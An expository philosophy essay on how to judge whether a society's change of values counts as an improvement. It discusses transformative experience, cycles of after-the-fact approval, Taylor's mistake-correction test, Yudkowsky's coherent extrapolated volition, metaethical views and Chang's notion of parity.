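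People may also be unable to judge a new way of life because they can't know what it is like. In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have done it and say it is fabulous, but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. Suppose a woman has no wish for children, but every parent she asks is delighted to be one. If she takes their advice, she is planning for the happiness of a future self whose values she doesn't share, but if she doesn't, she is ignoring the only people who know what being a parent is like.

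Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that groups can face such choices too. A company that adopts a new policy, for example, may end up with different priorities. According to Sebo and Paul, we don't know how likely each result is, and we also can't accurately say how good a result would be if we can't imagine it. A group that considers only futures it can imagine will judge them more accurately, but may miss chances to do much more good.

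Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, objects that a woman can rationally rely on what other people tell her about the value of motherhood, even if she can't imagine it. Societies are often better placed than individuals to rely on such reports, because one town can try a change before the others. Some changes are also easy to judge in advance. Nobody needs to have had smallpox to know that a world without it is better. But when a change alters people's values, the reports come from people whose values have already changed, so we need to know how much evidence their approval gives that the change was an improvement.

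### Why approval afterwards is not enough

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) uses a story about a clown to show that a father can do something terrible to his son even if the son later approves. The clown, an old member of the Fratellini family, explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a child, his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, but people now disapproved of this.

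One might reply that the father had damaged his son's judgment as well as his legs. But Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that even perfectly reasonable approval can fail to show that a choice was right. If a fourteen-year-old girl has a baby, she will love the child and be glad she had it. She should still wait, because her life will probably go much better if she does. Harman explains that the mother's later preference is reasonable because she loves that particular child. The girl can't yet love that child, so she doesn't have the same reason to prefer having it now.

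The same is true of societies. Most people alive today would not exist if their country's history had gone very differently, because their parents would never have met. They can reasonably be glad that history went as it did, wars included, and still think another history would have been better. Vanity can also influence judgments. In the Nautilus excerpt, Mulgan notes that the nineteenth-century writers who divided history into stages usually put themselves in the most advanced one.

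Howard thinks later approval can help justify a decision if we consider people's attitudes in all the relevant possible futures. A boy whose father left his legs alone would presumably be glad of that too, so the clown's gladness doesn't support breaking them. But people's own judgment doesn't always pick out one option as best, because they might be happy with a life-changing choice either way, as Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves*.

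If a change counts as an improvement whenever people approve of it afterwards, a series of changes can even lead to a contradiction. Suppose society A prizes close communities. It becomes B, which prizes personal freedom, and then C, which prizes great achievements. Eventually the people of C tire of competing and turn their society back into A. People approve of each change after it happens. By this standard, B is better than A, C is better than B, and A is better than C. But if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C must be better than A, so A can't also be better than C.

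A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, doubt that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. But the problem arises even with two societies, where that principle isn't needed. If A becomes B and later turns back into A, and people approve each time, the rule that approved changes are improvements implies that A and B are each better than the other, which is impossible.

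The old values can produce a circle too. If each society prefers its own ways to those of the society that follows it, the old values rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Even requiring approval from both sides doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the three societies rank themselves and one another like this:

| Society | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
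| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Suppose societies A and B both prefer B to A, B and C both prefer C to B, and C and A both prefer A to C. Each society's ranking is consistent, and the people before and after every change agree that it is an improvement, but three changes bring them back to where they started. As in Condorcet's voting cycles, different judges decide each comparison, so avoiding the cycle requires applying one consistent standard to the whole sequence.

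### Changes that correct a mistake

The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, suggests judging a change of view by how it came about. If people changed their view by clearing up a confusion, removing a contradiction or noticing something relevant that they had ignored, the change was a gain. His example is Pete, who screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he vaguely feels that the eldest child deserves more. Once he sees that he has been assuming this, he rejects it. Pete can be confident that he has grown morally, because he could hold his old belief only while he didn't recognise it for what it was.

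Taylor thinks we can argue with other people in the same way, by starting from something they already accept. He points out that even the Nazis didn't openly reject the ban on murder. They made excuses, claiming for example that their victims weren't really human or had committed terrible crimes, and reason can show that these excuses are false.

He applies a similar argument to the gruesome public executions of the eighteenth century. People at the time already thought pain was bad, but they also believed that a terrible crime upset the order of the universe and that a terrible punishment helped restore it. Once people have good reason to give up that belief, the badness of pain counts for much more.

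The change in what doctors told cancer patients also does well on this test. Doctors in 1961 already cared about their patients' welfare, but many thought the truth would destroy hope. Evidence that most patients wanted to know, and could cope with knowing, gave those doctors a reason they could themselves recognise for changing their practice.

Taylor claims that the later view is better than the earlier one, whatever else turns out to be true, but not that the later view is itself true. This helps us judge improvement, because we can know that a society has corrected a mistake without knowing what an ideal society would be like.

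However, a change can correct one mistake and introduce another. In the circle of three societies, B might see that A was wrong to think freedom destroys families, while forgetting something that A knew about loneliness. Every step could then correct a real mistake without making the society better overall. Taylor himself thinks we almost certainly lose some goods when we adopt universal values. He also accepts that argument may be unable to settle some disputes between very different cultures, and says we hardly understand what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs.

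It can also be hard to tell whether people have corrected a mistake or only adopted new values. People who join a cult, for example, often say that they were confused before. We should therefore ask whether people could have recognised the mistake from what they believed and cared about before they changed their minds. If Marta's grandmother distrusted the clinic because she thought its medicines were dangerous, she could learn from good evidence that she was wrong. But if she distrusted it only because she thought people should run their own affairs, it is not clear that she made a mistake.

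### The values people would reach

Yudkowsky's proposal goes further than correcting particular mistakes. In 2004 he was looking for a goal for a superintelligent AI, and he didn't trust its programmers, or anyone else, to write down the right moral principles. He suggested that the AI work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished to be and had grown up further together.

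In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one clear sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that this would protect other people. His real reason is hatred, which Fred himself thinks is never a good reason to kill. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred really wants.

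The AI would then look for wishes that people's extrapolated selves share. It would weigh how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. For example, if our distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying it.

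Yudkowsky was thinking about the future, but one could use the same idea to judge a past change. If Marta and her grandmother learned everything relevant about both ways of life, thought for as long as they liked, talked it over and ended up agreeing, their agreement would be much better evidence than either generation's present opinion.

Extrapolating people's values might not bring them into agreement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that people disagree only because they misunderstand a goal that their better selves would all endorse. It argues that societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts, even though their members want different things and no argument will change that. If this is right, extrapolation might reveal that people disagree more deeply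 than they thought.

The result may also depend on how we extrapolate. If Marta's grandmother first spends a year in Marta's country, she may come to love the comfort, but if she first spends a year running a larger shop, she may care even more about independence. We can't choose between these procedures by asking which leads to better values, because we need a procedure to determine which values are better. Yudkowsky would use people's extrapolated wishes to decide how to extrapolate them, but that still requires a starting point. He admits that different starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, as long as we end up somewhere nice to live. But the difference should matter to a person who wants to know whether a society has improved, because the answer might be yes from one starting point and no from another.

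The further we extrapolate what a person wants, the less the result may have to do with that person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated grid. Enough education might turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, but it is odd to say that he wanted to solve the puzzle all along.

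Yudkowsky saw a related danger in politics, because people are unreliable at guessing what others would want and too ready to interfere with them "for their own good". If someone has heard an argument and still disagrees, we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to know what that person really wants. Extrapolation is therefore a useful way to question our own values, but we should be suspicious of anyone who uses it to overrule other people's.

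### What a claim of improvement means

The remaining candidate is a standard independent of what anyone values or would value. Whether there is such a standard is a question in metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Suppose a society uses its growing intelligence to conquer its neighbours, and everyone in it calls this progress. Four metaethical views offer different explanations of how the whole society could be mistaken.

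Moral realists think "this society has improved" is true or false regardless of what anybody thinks, so everyone in that society can be wrong about it. They disagree about what makes such a claim true. Some point to natural facts, such as facts about well-being. Non-naturalists think there are moral facts in addition to the natural ones. *The despair of normative realism bot* describes this non-naturalist view.

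Realists have to explain how we could know these facts. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that evolution strongly influenced our values. If moral truth played no part in this, our values could be mostly right only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist could say that seeing the moral truth helped our ancestors survive, but a simpler explanation is that parents who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not parents should care. Some realists reply that it is no coincidence that we are right to value survival, because evolution made us value it and it usually is good. But this reply assumes that survival is usually good, which is one of the moral beliefs that Street asks them to defend.

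**Constructivism.** Street herself holds that what is valuable depends on what follows from the values people already have, together with the facts. The conquerors could all be mistaken if, say, they care most about their children's safety and haven't noticed that conquest makes enemies. But someone whose values are consistent and take account of all the facts can't be mistaken about what to value. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who wanted above all to torture people would have reason to do it, though she thinks real people are very unlikely to be like that. Other constructivists, including Korsgaard, hold that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity, so Caligula would be inconsistent.

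A relativist thinks that "better" always means better by some standard, such as a particular society's. This removes the contradiction from the circle, because B can be better than A by B's standards and worse by A's. The conquerors can be wrong about the facts or about what their standards imply, but their basic standards can't be wrong when judged by those same standards. The usual objection is that a reformer who challenges those basic standards must be mistaken by definition, even if she is the only person who objects to the conquest. A relativist can judge the conquerors by her own standards, but she can't claim that hers are correct for everyone.

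**Expressivism.** Expressivists hold that calling a change an improvement expresses an attitude, such as favouring it, rather than describing a moral fact. They can therefore say that the whole society is mistaken, because in saying so they reject its values rather than report them. They can also explain what is wrong with the circle, since a person who favours B over A, C over B and A over C has conflicting attitudes.

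Expressivists, who hold that value judgments express attitudes, have more trouble explaining the thought that their own society might be mistaken. Simon Blackburn explains it as the worry that we would change our minds if we improved our way of thinking. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that some mistakes might survive every change we would count as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, someone can say that other people are making such a mistake but can't make sense of making one themselves, which seems unjustifiably smug.

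Everyone can agree that a society is mistaken if it has its facts wrong or contradicts its own deepest values. The views differ most over a society that knows all the facts and still consistently prizes conquest. A realist can say that this society is wrong whatever anyone thinks, whereas Street would have to say that it has made no mistake. But actual conquerors usually rely on excuses, as the Nazis did, so we can often show that they are wrong without settling the metaethical dispute.

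### When neither society is better

Even a realist may find that neither of two societies is better. Suppose we know everything about Marta's country and her grandmother's and still can't rank either above the other. Like the hospital networks that the partial order left unranked, they needn't be equally good. If they were, one extra week of life in Marta's country would put it ahead, and it might not.

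The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things can be "on a par", meaning that we can compare them even though neither is better and they aren't equal. One of her examples is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that starts with the terrible one and ends with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small improvement can't turn two artists we can compare into two we can't, so we must be able to compare Mozart with Michelangelo.

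Critics compare this to arguing that removing one grain can never stop a heap from being a heap. John Broome, for example, thinks "better than" is vague in such cases, so it is indeterminate which of the two is better. For most practical purposes the result is similar, because on either account a society can have no decisive reason to prefer one way of life to the other.

Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can give ourselves a reason to choose one by committing to it. If Chang is right, and Marta's way of life and her grandmother's are on a par, the people of Marta's country could reasonably commit to either. Their later approval would not show that they had picked the better one, but neither would have been better than the other.

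A series of such choices can still make things worse. Suppose Marta's country gives up some of its medical care to bring back its shops and meetings, and the result is on a par with what it had. Years later it returns to its former way of life, but people live nine years longer than her grandmother's generation instead of ten. This may also be on a par with what came just before. But the country is worse off than when it started, because everything is the same except that people die a year earlier. A society should therefore compare its present condition with several points in its past, not just the latest one.

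### What people can agree on

We can judge many changes without deciding which account of flourishing is right. If a change does at least as well on every reasonable account, and better on some, we can call it an improvement. On most accounts, it is better if fewer children die and fewer people suffer untreated pain or live in fear of violence. Laukkonen and colleagues report that large cross-country studies of flourishing have found some universal patterns, such as the importance of social connections and childhood experiences, along with trade-offs that depend on context.

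This rule still requires value judgments, because somebody has to decide which accounts are reasonable. If a sect believes that pain purifies the soul, counting its view could prevent us from calling anaesthetics an improvement, while ignoring it could look like prejudice. Taylor's test can help if the sect's belief depends on a claim that its members could come to see as false, but it won't settle every case. The rule also doesn't cover changes that some reasonable accounts favour and others oppose.

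In those cases, people can at least agree on how to decide. Laukkonen and colleagues, writing about AI systems, distinguish guidance that people have consented to from goals that others impose on them. The same distinction applies to governments. A fair procedure doesn't guarantee a better result, but it gives people who expect to lose something important a chance to say so first. A society that is unsure can also try a change in a few towns and make sure it can be undone. Then some people will still know the old way of life well enough to notice what the others have lost.

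Marta's country can keep some of the changes since her grandmother's time and reverse others. Her longer life and freedom from pain are gains on nearly every account, and she could have had them without the council meetings ending. People who disagree about whose life was better could still agree to keep the clinic and bring back the meetings.
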